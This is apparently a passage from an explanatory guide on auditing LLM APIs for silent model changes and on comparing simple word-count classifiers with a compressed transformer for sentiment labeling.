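They then checked 189 real services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. Using a well-known open model through an API therefore does not guarantee stability. None of the four providers they asked confirmed a change. The method can't distinguish new weights from new software or hardware, and only 23% of the services they could reach returned the probabilities it needs. It also doesn't measure how many sentiment labels flipped, so the fixed review set should be run after an alarm.

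If the weights are public, the company can also compare the service with a copy it runs itself. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for this. The test's requests resemble ordinary use, so it is harder for a dishonest provider to recognize them and answer with the genuine model.

### Testing a simple word-count classifier

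Before accepting a compressed transformer, the company should check whether it needs a transformer at all. Khan and Tiwari compared Laya with logistic regression classifiers, training one for each of six tasks. These classifiers used counts of words, word pairs and short character strings, with less weight on common ones. Over 1,008 test items, the word-count classifiers scored 89.9% and the fine-tuned Laya scored 84.2%. A heavily compressed Laya, with six layers removed, 6-bit weights and a smaller vocabulary, scored 77.5%.

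Unequal training data explains much of the gap. The word-count classifiers were trained on 1,707 multilingual texts and 443 HR texts, while Laya had been trained on 399 multilingual texts and no HR texts. On the other four tasks combined, Laya led by 92.3% to 88.1%. The six tasks did not include the English sentiment set, so the comparison does not show which approach is better for film or product reviews.

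The difference in size and speed is much clearer. An average word-count classifier took up 2.3 MiB and needed 1.2 milliseconds per text on one processor thread, while Laya took up 804 MiB and needed 132 milliseconds on eight threads. A company that asks one fixed question and has a few hundred labeled reviews can train such a classifier at little cost and include it in the same test.

The simple classifier still has to pass the tests on negated and mixed opinions. Word pairs can capture "not good", but not a negation that comes several words before the opinion. The classifier would also label many texts differently from the existing transformer, so it is better suited to a company that needs correct labels than to one that needs the same labels as before.
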